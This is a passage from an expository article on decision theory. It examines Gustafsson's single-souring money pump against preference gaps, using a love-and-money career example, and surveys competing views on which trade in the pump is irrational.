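# Single-souring and related money pumps against preference gaps

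## Preference gaps and what a money pump has to show

In decision theory, an agent has a preference gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. People comparing a career in music with one in accountancy often seem to have such a gap. According to the standard theory of rational choice, a rational agent has no preference gaps. Some philosophers defend this requirement with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In the simplest pump against gaps, the agent swaps option A for B, and then swaps B for a slightly worse version of A. What these trades prove about the agent's preferences, if anything, depends on what a gap is and what a money pump has to show.

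### Gaps and indifference

Preferences hold between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A fifty-fifty lottery between a holiday and a bicycle is a prospect, and so is getting the holiday for certain, which decision theorists call a sure prospect.

The basic relation between prospects is weak preference. Write X ≿ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". The other relations come from it by definition:

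- X ≻ Y, strict preference: X ≿ Y, and not Y ≿ X.
- X ∼ Y, indifference: X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- X ∥ Y, a preference gap: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. It allows strict preference and indifference but rules out gaps. Gustafsson (2022), who defends Completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates a gap (a "preferential gap" in the book) with an apple and an orange, and cites Sartre's more serious example of choosing between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country.

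An agent that has to choose between X and Y, and sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, may still violate Completeness. It may lack a strict preference because it is indifferent or because it has a preference gap. A single choice doesn't distinguish the two, but a small change to one of the options does. Someone offered two pots, each with ten one-dollar bills in it, will be indifferent between them. Adding a dollar to the first pot will make them prefer it, and removing a dollar from it will make them prefer the second. The same person may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they would still have none when the egg came with an extra dollar or a dollar less, they have a preference gap.

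A sweetening of X, written X+, is a prospect just like X except that it is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about. A souring of X, written X-, is just like X except that it is certainly worse in one such respect. Gustafsson uses sourings to state the distinguishing feature of a preference gap as a principle, Weak Insensitivity to Souring: if X ∥ Y, then either X has a souring X- such that X ≻ X- ∥ Y, or Y has a souring Y- such that Y ≻ Y- ∥ X.

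Gustafsson treats this as a stipulation. If every souring on either side would close a supposed gap, one may as well count it as indifference. Without some such difference, the distinction between gaps and indifference would make no practical difference, since relabeling all the indifferences of an agent that obeys the standard theory as gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit. The principle guarantees only that some souring on one side or the other leaves the gap open. Gustafsson's Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity adds the substantive assumption that a gap that tolerates sourings on one side also tolerates them on the other.

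Philosophers also use the test in reverse, as evidence that someone has a preference gap. Suppose someone prefers neither A nor B to the other, and adding a dollar to A does not make them prefer it to B. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would have to prefer A plus a dollar to B, because they prefer it to A. They don't, so they must have a gap. This inference assumes transitivity, in that anyone who prefers one option to a second, and is indifferent between the second and a third, must prefer the first to the third. Some people's preferences might not meet this condition. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. Suppose this drinker likes sweeter coffee and is indifferent wherever they taste no difference. They then prefer three lumps to one but are indifferent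 between two lumps and either of the others, so they pass the test for a gap without having one. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) set out to derive which rationality conditions the inference needs. They suggest that such tests threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the underlying relation is complete.

### Love and money

Someone making a money-pump argument can stipulate an agent's preferences, without having to detect gaps by observing the agent. A small numerical example is then enough to work out which trades those preferences allow.

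An agent cares about love and money and scores each career on both, written (love, money). Career A, accountancy, scores (0, 10), and career B, music, scores (10, 0). The agent has no precise exchange rate between love and money. One weighting gives love 0.4 and money 0.6, and the other gives love 0.6 and money 0.4. The agent prefers one career to another only if it scores higher on both weightings. If the weightings disagree about two careers, the agent has a preference gap between them.

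A scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 on the first weighting and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on the second. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

| Option | (love, money) | Love 0.4, money 0.6 | Love 0.6, money 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (0, 11) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A | (0, 10) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A- | (0, 9) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| A-- | (0, 8) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| B- | (9, 0) | 3.6 | 5.4 |

A scores higher than A- on both weightings (6 against 5.4, and 4 against 3.6), so A ≻ A-. A scores higher than B on the first weighting (6 against 4) but lower on the second (4 against 6), so A ∥ B. Souring A does not close this gap, since A- still scores higher than B on the first weighting (5.4 against 4) and lower on the second (3.6 against 6), so A- ∥ B. Souring B instead also leaves the gap in place, with B ≻ B- and A ∥ B-.

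Either weighting alone would rank every option. The gap arises because the agent prefers one option to another only when both weightings agree. The agent can still compare love with money in some cases. Both weightings favor music if the accountant's money score is below 6⅔ and accountancy if it is above 15, so the agent has a preference in those cases. The gap covers the scores in between.

### What depends on Completeness

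Preferences like these do not look foolish, and Completeness has never had many enthusiastic defenders. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, and found it hard to accept as a description of real people or even as a norm. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) opens with that remark and sets out to do without the axiom. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, rejects the axiom both as a norm and as a description, and uses incomplete preferences to analyse familiar oddities of human choice, such as the sunk cost effect and people's attachment to the status quo.

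The axiom matters all the same, because expected utility theory cannot do without it. That theory requires that there be a function u, giving each final outcome o a number, such that for all prospects X and Y

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in X. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so an agent of this kind can have no gaps. The love-and-money agent shows the clash directly. Since it prefers A to A-, u(A) must be greater than u(A-). The number u(B) can then equal one of them at most, so the function will report a strict preference between B and the other one, and the agent has no such preference.

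For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, expected utility theory follows from four axioms: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Independence requires, roughly, that an agent who prefers X to Y still does so when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third prospect. Continuity requires that when X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between them is worse. Gustafsson offers a money pump for each of the first three axioms and something close to one for Continuity. The argument for Completeness relies on none of the other axioms, but the argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, the one for Independence assumes both, and the one for Continuity assumes all three. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, had already argued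 that the pump for Transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. So if the pump for Completeness fails, the arguments for the other three axioms lose a premise.

The money-pump argument against cycles of strict preference does not use the Completeness axiom, so it stands even if that axiom is rejected. It is also the clearest example of how a money pump works.

### Trees and foresight

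Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000. For the prestige, the candidate prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the candidate prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays so much more. The dean, who knows these preferences, charges $20 each time to swap the full post for the assistant one, the assistant post for the associate one, and the associate post for the full one. The candidate ends up with the original contract and has lost $60.

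As it stands, this proves little, because the candidate may not have foreseen the later offers, and a swindler who knows more than the victim can take money from anyone, however sensible their preferences. A money-pump argument therefore has to show that an agent who is otherwise rational, and who knows the whole set-up before the first offer, still ends up paying for what it could have kept for free.

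To check whether a set-up passes, philosophers draw it as a decision tree. Each node is a point at which the agent chooses, and each branch leads to another node or to a final outcome. An agent with foresight can use backward induction, which means choosing now in light of what it predicts it would choose at later nodes. In the dean's case, the candidate can predict that they would pay at the third offer to get the full post back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with the full post and $60 down, while refusing it would leave them with the assistant post and $20 down. They like the assistant post better, so they would refuse. The first offer is then in effect a choice between the assistant post for $20 and the full post for nothing. Foresight blocks the pump because the candidate accepts the first offer, stops there, and has paid $20 once for a job they prefer to the one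 they came in with.

A different arrangement of the offers avoids this problem. In the Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from joint work with Wlodek Rabinowicz, the candidate again starts with the full post. The dean first asks for $20 to let them keep it and leave. If they refuse, the dean offers the associate post in exchange for the full one; if they refuse again, the dean offers the assistant post for the full one. The candidate would take the assistant post at the last node. Knowing this, they would take the associate post at the middle node, since they prefer it to the assistant one. So the first choice is effectively between the full post less $20 and the associate post. If $20 is a small enough sum, the candidate still prefers the full post and pays, even though they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

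This reasoning assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational status of an option at a node depends only on what can still be reached from that node. On this principle, when the candidate in the first story holds the associate contract and considers paying for the full one, it doesn't matter that they had the full one for free an hour earlier, because no branch leads back to that point. An agent that bases its choices on what it has already turned down violates the principle, and whether that is a fault is one of the main disputes between critics and defenders of preference gaps.

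### What makes the loss irrational

Even if a pump works and the agent pays knowingly, the argument must still connect the payment with irrationality. Gustafsson does this in two steps.

The first is the Principle of Unexploitability. Let X- be a souring of X, and suppose that the agent prefers X to X-. Suppose also that two plans are available to the agent at some node. One yields X and is the only plan that amounts to turning down every offer, while the other yields X-. According to the principle, if the agent knows what decision problem it faces, it is irrational for it to follow the second plan and so pay for what it could have kept by turning down every offer.

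An agent violates the principle only if it ends with a souring of what it started with. The love-and-money agent violates it by starting with A and ending with A-, because love is still at 0 and money has dropped from 10 to 9. Ending with B, or even B-, does not violate it, since neither is a souring of A. The payment can be in anything the agent cares about, not just money, and can be of any size. The condition about walking away keeps the principle from forbidding an agent to end with X- whenever some plan would have given it X. Gustafsson rejects that simpler rule as too strong because, in some cases with an infinite series of trades, agents with clearly rational preferences would violate it.

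The second step is to infer from the payment that the preferences are irrational. The candidate who pays the dean upfront chooses sensibly, given what they would do later, so the fault, if there is one, lies in their cyclic preferences. The argument therefore relies on the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if there is a possible situation in which a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, then rationality rules out that combination in every possible situation. Gustafsson's idea is that rationality does not depend on luck, so two agents with the same preferences do not differ in rationality merely because one of them has met a dean who exploits those preferences.

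It therefore does not matter how likely the pump is, because it serves as a test case, in the way that a single counterexample tells against a general rule however rarely it comes up. Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think it improbable that it will ever face such a set-up, which would be a good objection if the argument were a forecast of losses. The argument does assume that the decision tree is possible, and it might not be, since some outcomes might be unable to occur in the required order. The agent could escape by changing its preferences halfway through, but if it has to give them up to stop paying, the argument has succeeded. Someone who thinks of rationality as doing well in the circumstances one can expect to meet will probably not grant Preferential Invulnerability, and for them a pump shows only that certain preferences would lead to losses in unusual circumstances.

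That principle depends heavily on the word "forces". A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing, since the candidate has a strict preference at each node and refusing would mean acting against it. A pump is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but is optional at one or more steps. With preference gaps, we should expect to find non-forcing pumps first. An agent that swaps A for B, and then B for A-, ends up with a souring of A, but at neither node did it strictly prefer the option it took to the one it gave up. It could have kept B at the second node without acting against any preference, so its preferences did not force it to pay.

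## The single-souring pump: from A to B to a worse A

Gustafsson calls this pair of trades the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to Ruth Chang, who published it in 1997. The agent gets two offers and knows about both before it answers the first.

At node 1 the agent holds A, the accountancy career at (0, 10). It can keep A, which ends the sequence of choices, or trade it for B, the music career at (10, 0), and move to node 2. There it can keep B or trade it for A-, accountancy at (0, 9). So the agent can end with A, B or A-. Keeping A is the only plan that turns down every offer, so A is the walk-away option, and A- is a souring of A.

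The tree requires only a preference gap between A and B and a slightly worse version of A that also has a gap with B. The two principles about souring provide that version, though there may be exceptions. For example, someone who cannot compare existing with never existing may have a gap between the two, and it is hard to say what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson sets this case aside by considering only prospects that someone could face in a decision.

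### Short sight and foresight

A myopic agent, in Gustafsson's terms, treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. At node 1 it compares only A with B, and because there is a preference gap between them, it can swap without acting against a preference. At node 2 it compares only B with A-, and it can swap again for the same reason. If it swaps both times, it has lost a unit of money.

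Without the gap, myopia would not produce this loss. An equally myopic agent that is indifferent between A and B might swap A for B. But it prefers A to A-, so, given transitivity, it also prefers B to A- and will turn down the second offer.

An agent that surveys all the plans at the start can also end up with A- if it ignores what it might do later. Gustafsson calls this naive choice. A naive agent compares the outcomes of all the available plans, picks an acceptable one, and starts towards it. Suppose an outcome is acceptable if the agent prefers no other available outcome to it. At node 1 this rule excludes A-, because the agent prefers A, and allows both A and B. The agent chooses B and gives up A. At node 2 only B and A- are left. Since A is no longer available, the same rule now allows the agent to take A-.

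An agent with foresight would try backward induction, which protected the job candidate from the dean's original scheme. The candidate had a strict preference at the last node and could predict their choice from it. The love-and-money agent has a gap at node 2, so it can't predict from its preferences whether it would take B or A-. Gustafsson points out that it is then unclear how the agent should take that choice into account at node 1. Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, going on may seem acceptable. Gustafsson eventually argues that the first trade is irrational, but the argument relies on more than backward induction.

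The agent might know from experience how it tends to settle such gaps. Let q be the probability that it would take A- at node 2, and suppose that it judges a lottery by its expected score on each weighting. The following is a calculation on the example. Going on to node 2 then has an expected score of

- 4 + 1.4q with love at 0.4 and money at 0.6, where A scores 6;
- 6 - 2.4q with love at 0.6 and money at 0.4, where A scores 4.

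The first expression is never more than 5.4, so A always scores higher on that weighting, but on the other weighting it scores higher only if q is greater than 5/6. For an agent that expects to toss a fair coin at node 2, the expected scores are 4.7 and 4.8, so it also has a preference gap between A and that lottery. Predicting its own behavior therefore makes the agent strictly prefer to keep A only if it is more than five-sixths sure that it would otherwise end up with A-.

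### May the agent make the first trade?

In *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, Peterson (2007) argued that a money pump can exploit people who accept certain views about value. On one of these views, whose best-known defender is Chang, two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. On another, which Nien-he Hsieh proposed as an alternative, two such things belong to the same "clump" of value.

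Peterson's central premise is that value guides choice. One may not choose the less valuable of two things, but Peterson allows either choice if they are equally valuable, on a par or in the same clump. Suppose that A is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A-, a worse version of A. Someone who holds A may choose B, and may then choose A- over B. The premise allows both choices, but together they take the person from A to something worse.

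Gustafsson objects that Peterson's case for permitting the first trade tacitly assumes a myopic agent. The premise is about a choice between A and B, but at node 1 an agent that looks ahead is choosing between A and a further choice that may leave it with A-. Even if it may choose B over A when those are the only options, it doesn't follow that it may go to node 2.

One could get around this by making the second offer a surprise, so that the first looks like a simple choice between A and B. *Clumps and Pumps* (2012), a reply to Peterson, includes surprise in the set-up because someone might otherwise object that it is irrational to start a series of choices that one knows will leave one worse off. But a money pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole set-up in advance, and an agent surprised by the second offer does not know it. Peterson's premise therefore covers the first trade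 only if the agent is short-sighted or uninformed, and in either case a defender of gaps can blame that rather than the gap.

The argument against clumps faces a further difficulty, because Peterson takes Hsieh to accept that nothing belongs to more than one clump. He says that a pump would otherwise be trivial to construct. If B could share one clump with A and another with A-, the agent would make both trades as before. But if each item belongs to only one clump, B cannot connect A with A- unless all three are in the same clump. *Clumps and Pumps* concludes that Peterson has not shown that believers in clumps can be exploited.

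Gustafsson also disagrees with Peterson about what a gap permits. Peterson holds that either option is permitted, whereas Gustafsson holds that neither is, although choosing either one is not irrational. Gustafsson defines an irrational act as one that is not rationally permitted when refraining from it is, so an act is not irrational if neither it nor refraining is permitted. At each step of the pump, a myopic agent therefore has permission on Peterson's view, but merely violates no prohibition on Gustafsson's. The trades are the same on either view, as Gustafsson acknowledges.

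### A poor scheme for an exploiter

Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza introduced the distinction between forcing and non-forcing pumps in 2010, and Gustafsson uses the single-souring pump to illustrate the non-forcing kind. In this pump, the agent's preferences never require it to swap. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser suggested in 1977 that people in such cases "pick" rather than choose, because no preference settles the matter and something else must, such as a habit or a coin toss.

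Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has a gap. Half the time it keeps A at node 1. The other half it moves on and tosses again, so it ends with B a quarter of the time and A- a quarter of the time. The souring costs one unit of money, so the average loss from it is a quarter of a unit.

Other ways of settling gaps give different results. An agent that takes each new offer unless it prefers what it has will always end with A-, while an agent that keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer will never leave A. These agents and the coin-tosser can have the same preferences, so preferences alone don't determine how much the pump will earn.

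The exploiter has to give up B before it can gain anything, and the agent may then decide to keep B. In that case, as Gustafsson observes, the exploiter has merely traded B for A. This trade may not be in the exploiter's interest, and it isn't against the agent's.

For a rough estimate of the risk, suppose the exploiter values B at c units of money more than A. Against the coin-tossing agent, it gains one unit a quarter of the time and loses c units a quarter of the time, for an average gain of (1 - c)/4. The scheme is therefore profitable on average only if c is less than 1, the amount of the souring. If c is 2, the exploiter loses an average of a quarter of a unit per attempt. The dean in the Upfront Money Pump doesn't face this risk, because the candidate's preferences require them to pay at the first node.

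### A loss without an exploiter

The agent can end up worse off even if nobody profits. An accountant might leave the profession to become a musician and later return at a lower salary. No one has cheated them, and they may not have preferred the new career to the old one at either switch. But they knew from the start that they could stay in accountancy at the higher salary, and their career is now worse for them in one respect and better in none.

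The Principle of Unexploitability counts this sequence of choices as irrational, whether or not anyone gains from it.

In the example, trading A for B raises the agent's score from 4 to 6 if love is weighted at 0.6 and money at 0.4. Trading B for A- raises it from 4 to 5.4 if love is weighted at 0.4 and money at 0.6. Each trade is an improvement on one weighting, but together they take the agent from A to A-, which lowers its score on both. Gustafsson reports that Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the single-souring pump in this way. Rabinowicz represents the agent as undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A- and A ≻ A- ≻ B, which are the rankings the two weightings give. He concludes that neither trade need be irrational although the sequence is, but Gustafsson disputes this.

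How one describes the agent's indecision also matters. In the 2016 paper on indeterminacy, which compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law, Gustafsson distinguishes two interpretations. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or they may be complete but indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which way they go. Suppose the accountant's preferences are indeterminate, and each weighting is one way of making them precise. If the money-leaning weighting is correct, the accountant acted against their preference by leaving accountancy (from 6 down to 4). If the love-leaning weighting is correct, they did so by going back (from 6 down to 3.6). Either way, they made one trade against their preference, though there is no fact about which trade it was. If their preferences are instead incomplete, neither trade went against a preference, so a critic has to find fault with the two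 in combination.

Even if the sequence is irrational, it doesn't follow that the gap is irrational, since the accountant's preferences did not force them into the sequence. Gustafsson allows that an additional requirement that never conflicts with the agent's preferences might block a non-forcing pump. A defender of gaps can therefore accept that the accountant made a mistake and look for a rule that would have prevented it.

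### How much repetition can take

A loss of one unit is small, but the exploiter can start again. After one round the agent holds A- and still has a gap between A- and B, so the exploiter can offer it B again, and then A--, which is (0, 8). The following figures are all calculated from the example.

| Accountancy | Love 0.4, money 0.6 | Love 0.6, money 0.4 | Compared with B (4.0 and 6.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
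| (0, 10) | 6.0 | 4.0 | gap |
| (0, 9) | 5.4 | 3.6 | gap |
| (0, 8) | 4.8 | 3.2 | gap |
| (0, 7) | 4.2 | 2.8 | gap |
| (0, 6) | 3.6 | 2.4 | B preferred |

At one unit a round, the exploiter can complete three rounds. In the fourth, the agent would hold B and be offered (0, 6), which scores lower than B on both weightings, so it would refuse. Since the gap closes once the money score falls below 6⅔, the exploiter can take no more than 3⅓ of the original ten units by souring A alone. Smaller steps allow more rounds but don't raise this limit. At a tenth of a unit a round, the exploiter could complete 33 rounds and take 3.3 units.

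If money came only in whole units, the exploiter could still use lotteries as sourings. Gustafsson suggests this for agents who care only about things that come in indivisible amounts. After three rounds, the exploiter could offer a lottery between (0, 7) and (0, 6). If the agent judges lotteries by their expected scores, there is still a preference gap between this lottery and B as long as the chance of (0, 6) is no more than one in three.

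Three full rounds take six swaps. A coin-tossing agent has only a 1 in 64 chance of accepting six offers in a row, but a patient exploiter can repeat any offer the agent declines. The chance that the agent accepts at least six offers is about 61 percent with twelve offers in all, and over 99 percent with twenty-four. Repeating offers therefore almost eliminates this agent's chance of escape, which made the two-offer pump such a poor scheme.

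However, persistence also makes the loss easier to foresee. An agent that expects to toss a coin at each of twelve offers has expected scores of about 4.2 and 3.7, whereas A scores 6 and 4. If it can leave with A at the outset, it now strictly prefers to do so, which it did not when there were only two offers. An agent that settles gaps by keeping what it has does not need to leave, because it can decline all twelve offers.

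The limit of 3⅓ depends on B's staying at (10, 0) while A gets worse. An exploiter could sour both options in turn, offering (10, 0) for (0, 10), then (0, 9), then (9, 0), then (0, 8), and so on. Write m for the money score of the accountancy career and l for the love score of the music career. The agent has a gap between them as long as

0.6m ≥ 0.4l and 0.6l ≥ 0.4m.

In other words, the smaller of the two scores must be at least two-thirds of the larger, whatever their absolute size. With cuts of one unit, the agent will keep trading until it holds (2, 0) and the next offer is (0, 1), which is only half as large. By then it has lost eight of its ten units without ever acting against a preference.

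With proportional cuts, the trades can continue indefinitely. If each new accountancy offer is a tenth smaller than the music career the agent holds, and the exploiter then offers a music career of the same size, the ratio never falls below nine-tenths. After seven rounds the agent has less than half of what it started with, and after twenty-two it has less than a tenth. The only limit on the loss is the original ten units. At the outset, the agent would have refused to trade A directly for any of the later music careers, since (6, 0) already scores lower than A on both weightings. It ends up with them because it compares each offer only with what it holds at the time.

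A narrower gap doesn't prevent large losses if both options can be soured. If the agent's weightings for love were 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, the agent could lose at most about 1.8 units when only A was soured. If both options were soured in turn, the agent could still lose almost everything, as long as each offer was at least nine-elevenths the size of what the agent held.

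## Which of the two trades is the mistake?

The accountant who becomes a musician and later returns to accountancy on a lower salary makes two decisions. If the two together are irrational, then leaving was irrational, returning was, or only the combination was. Philosophers have defended all three answers. The disagreement matters to defenders of preference gaps because they need a rule that would have prevented the loss, and they have to say when the accountant should have followed it.

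### Blaming the departure from A

Gustafsson blames the first trade, and the argument starts from what the agent would regret. An agent that ends with A- would rather have A, which it turned down at node 1, so it has reason to regret that choice. It has no reason to regret its choice at node 2, where it turned down only B, which it does not prefer to A-.

This does not yet tell against an agent that leaves A and then keeps B, since that agent may have no regrets at all. Gustafsson extends the verdict to it with four premises:

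- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: suppose an agent prefers X to its souring X-, chooses at one node between X and moving on, and chooses at the next node between X- and Y. If it knows all this at the start, then moving on and taking X- violates a requirement of rationality.
- The Principle of Rational Decomposition: if a sequence of choices violates a requirement of rationality, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, then at least one of the choices is.
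- The Principle of Future-Choice Independence: whether an option at a node is rational, and whether the agent's beliefs and preferences there are rational, does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
- Decision-Tree Separability, which the Upfront Money Pump also needs: only what the agent can still reach bears on the rational status of an option.

The Irrationality of Single Sourings is slightly broader than the Principle of Unexploitability, which applies only if A is what the agent gets by turning down every offer. Suppose a musician refuses an accountancy job at the full salary, then accepts the same job at a lower one. Refusing both offers would have left them a musician, not an accountant on the full salary, so the Principle of Unexploitability does not apply. Their choices are still irrational under the broader principle, because they knew they could have the better-paid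 job.

Rational Decomposition makes an exception for agents whose preferences are already irrational, such as the job candidate who pays the dean. For other agents, Gustafsson finds it hard to see where else the irrationality of a sequence could come from. In some familiar cases, two acts are each fine but their combination is not. Adding lemon alone or vinegar alone might improve a sauce, for example, though adding both would ruin it. Gustafsson replies that such examples work only if the agent decides on both acts in a single choice. If a cook has already added lemon, the later choice to add vinegar is plainly a mistake.

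The derivation goes as follows for the love-and-money agent.

1. Suppose that the agent trades A for B at node 1 and violates no requirement of rationality. Its beliefs and preferences are then in order.
2. Consider what would be true if it took A- at node 2, whether or not it actually will. A later choice cannot change what it believed and preferred up to that point. By Future-Choice Independence, those beliefs and preferences would still be in order.
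3. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, its two choices together would violate a requirement of rationality.
4. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the two choices would be irrational.
5. By Decision-Tree Separability, taking A- would not be irrational, because the agent can reach only A- and B from node 2 and does not prefer B to A-. So the first trade would be the irrational one.
6. By Future-Choice Independence again, the status of the first trade cannot depend on what the agent goes on to do. The trade is therefore irrational even if the agent keeps B, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

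Since the argument works for any options arranged in this way, Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. This principle applies to an agent that prefers X to X- and does not prefer Y to X-. If the agent knows at node n that it can either take X or move to node n\*, where it will have to choose between X- and Y, then it must take X. An agent that follows this rule keeps A, so it loses nothing in the single-souring pump, although Gustafsson then builds a longer pump that exploits the same caution.

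In his 2016 paper on indeterminacy, Gustafsson took a milder view, on which leaving A is irrational if the agent later takes A- and permissible if it keeps B. If two accountants leave for music in exactly the same state of mind and only one eventually goes back, the milder view implies that only that one was irrational to leave, because of a decision neither had yet made. Future-Choice Independence excludes such a view, though it allows the accountants' *beliefs* about their later decisions to matter. The drawback is that someone who leaves accountancy and happily remains a musician for life has made the same mistake as someone who comes back.

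Gustafsson has another argument for keeping A, which is slightly less conclusive by his own account. It extends backward induction to agents that cannot predict their own choices. Call an outcome of an option rationally allowed if the agent could reach it by taking that option and then making only choices that are not irrational. According to precautionary backward induction, it is irrational to choose X over Y if

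- some rationally allowed outcome of X is less preferred than some rationally allowed outcome of Y, and
- no rationally allowed outcome of Y is less preferred than any rationally allowed outcome of X.

If the agent moves to node 2, the allowed outcomes are B and A-, while keeping A leads only to A. The agent prefers A to A- and does not prefer B to A. Moving on could therefore lead to an outcome it considers worse than A, but not to one it considers better, so it should keep A.

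"No upside" must mean that the agent strictly prefers none of the possible outcomes to A. In a more ordinary sense, moving on does have an upside, because B scores 6 to A's 4 when love has the greater weight. An agent that judges by expected scores prefers A only when its chance of ending with A- is above five-sixths, so at one in a hundred it still has a preference gap between A and moving on. Even the certain loss of a unit of money does not close its gap between accountancy and music, so it is odd that a tiny chance of the same loss should close the gap here. The reasoning would suit an agent that was indifferent between A and B, since any risk of something worse would make it prefer A. But that agent would prefer B to A-, so it would not run that risk.

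### Blaming the return to A-

If trading A for B was not a mistake, perhaps the agent should keep B. At node 2 it might reason from the assumption that its earlier choice was rational. If it took A- now, it would in effect have chosen A- when it could have kept A, which would have been irrational. So it must have been aiming for B, and it should keep it.

Game theorists call this kind of reasoning forward induction. They usually apply it to other players, since assuming that an opponent's past moves were rational can often help a player work out what the opponent will do next. Gustafsson accepts that an agent might sometimes learn about its own future choices in this way. But at node 2 the agent is making its last choice, so it has no later choices to predict, and Gustafsson sees no reason why it should still matter to the agent whether its earlier choice was rational.

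The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a simpler policy that needs no assumption about whether the earlier choice was rational. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down some option X never later chooses anything it strictly disprefers to X. So an agent that has given up A will not take A-. It may still take A+, accountancy at (0, 11), if offered it in exchange for B.

Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness without ever requiring it to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what offers it will get, and can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turns down X at node 1 and moves to node 2, where it has to choose between Y and Z. If it preferred X to both, it would have foreseen this choice and taken X. So at least one of them is an option that it does not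 prefer X to.

Now suppose that the policy required the agent to act against a preference at node 2. The policy would have to exclude one option, say Y, and leave only Z, even though the agent prefers Y to Z. But the policy excludes Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent then also prefers X to Z. Preferring X to both options contradicts the earlier result from foresight. If there are more options at node 2, the same reasoning shows that the agent never prefers an excluded option to an allowed one.

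The policy depends on the assumptions about foresight. If someone unexpectedly took B away after the first trade and left the agent to choose between A- and A--, the policy would exclude both. With foresight, the policy works well even against an exploiter who sours accountancy and music in turn. The agent would swap (0, 10) for (10, 0), refuse (0, 9), and lose nothing.

Gustafsson objects that A is a sunk cost at node 2. The agent can no longer have it, so its absence is not a reason for or against any option still available. Yan (2022), in *Seeming incomparability and rational choice*, defends the same restriction with an example from David Ramsey Steele. Suppose someone would not think it worthwhile to finish a half-dug canal if the existing half were natural. Having dug that half themselves at great expense does not make finishing it any more worthwhile.

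The policy does make choices depend on history in a similar way. Suppose two agents with the love-and-money preferences each have to choose between A- and B-, between which they have a preference gap. One gave up A to get B-, and the other gave up B to get A-. Under the policy, the first must keep B- and the second must keep A-, even though they have the same preferences and are choosing between the same two careers.

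The agent's case also differs from the canal in an important way, because people who throw good money after bad choose something worse than another option they still have, whereas Thornley's agent never does. It considers past options only when its preferences don't settle the choice. Yan grants that this difference makes the appeal to past options less objectionable. Yan also grants that rationality may permit an agent to settle such a choice by looking at what it gave up, just as it may permit a coin toss, but denies that rationality could require the agent to use its past options this way.

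Thornley needs only the claim that following the policy is permissible, because he is asking how a capable agent would behave. Such an agent has good reason to adopt a policy that prevents losses and never goes against its preferences, even if its behavior no longer looks like that of an agent with preference gaps. Gustafsson, however, is asking what rationality demands. If following the policy is optional, an agent that breaks it at node 2 does nothing irrational there, and step 5 of the derivation still implies that the first trade is the mistake. If following it is compulsory, Decision-Tree Separability is false and the derivation fails. So the policy can prevent losses without showing that the second trade is the mistake.

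One might argue that an agent that gave up A planning to keep B must keep B at node 2. This follows if rationality requires what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows a plan it has adopted unless it prefers to deviate from it. Gustafsson's reply concerns a longer tree but also applies to this one. When the agent adopted its plan, it did not prefer the plan that ends with B to the plan that ends with A-. It presumably passed over A- only because it could have had A instead. At node 2 A is no longer available, so it is hard to say why switching to A- would be irrational. This reply will persuade only someone who already thinks that unavailable options cannot supply reasons, which is what Decision-Tree Separability amounts to here.

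Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, describes a more modest fault in going back. In his example, Sartre's student has a fairly safe way of escaping to join the Free French (A) but chooses to stay with his mother (B). By the next day the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one (A-). Broome once thought that the student does nothing wrong, and that his only protection is the tendency of intentions to persist. He later came to think that it is irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it, so a student who left thoughtlessly on the second day would be at fault. But a student who thought again, and still found neither option better, could leave without irrationality. This requirement will therefore not stop a money pump, which is supposed to work on an agent that thinks about every offer.

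### Blaming neither trade on its own

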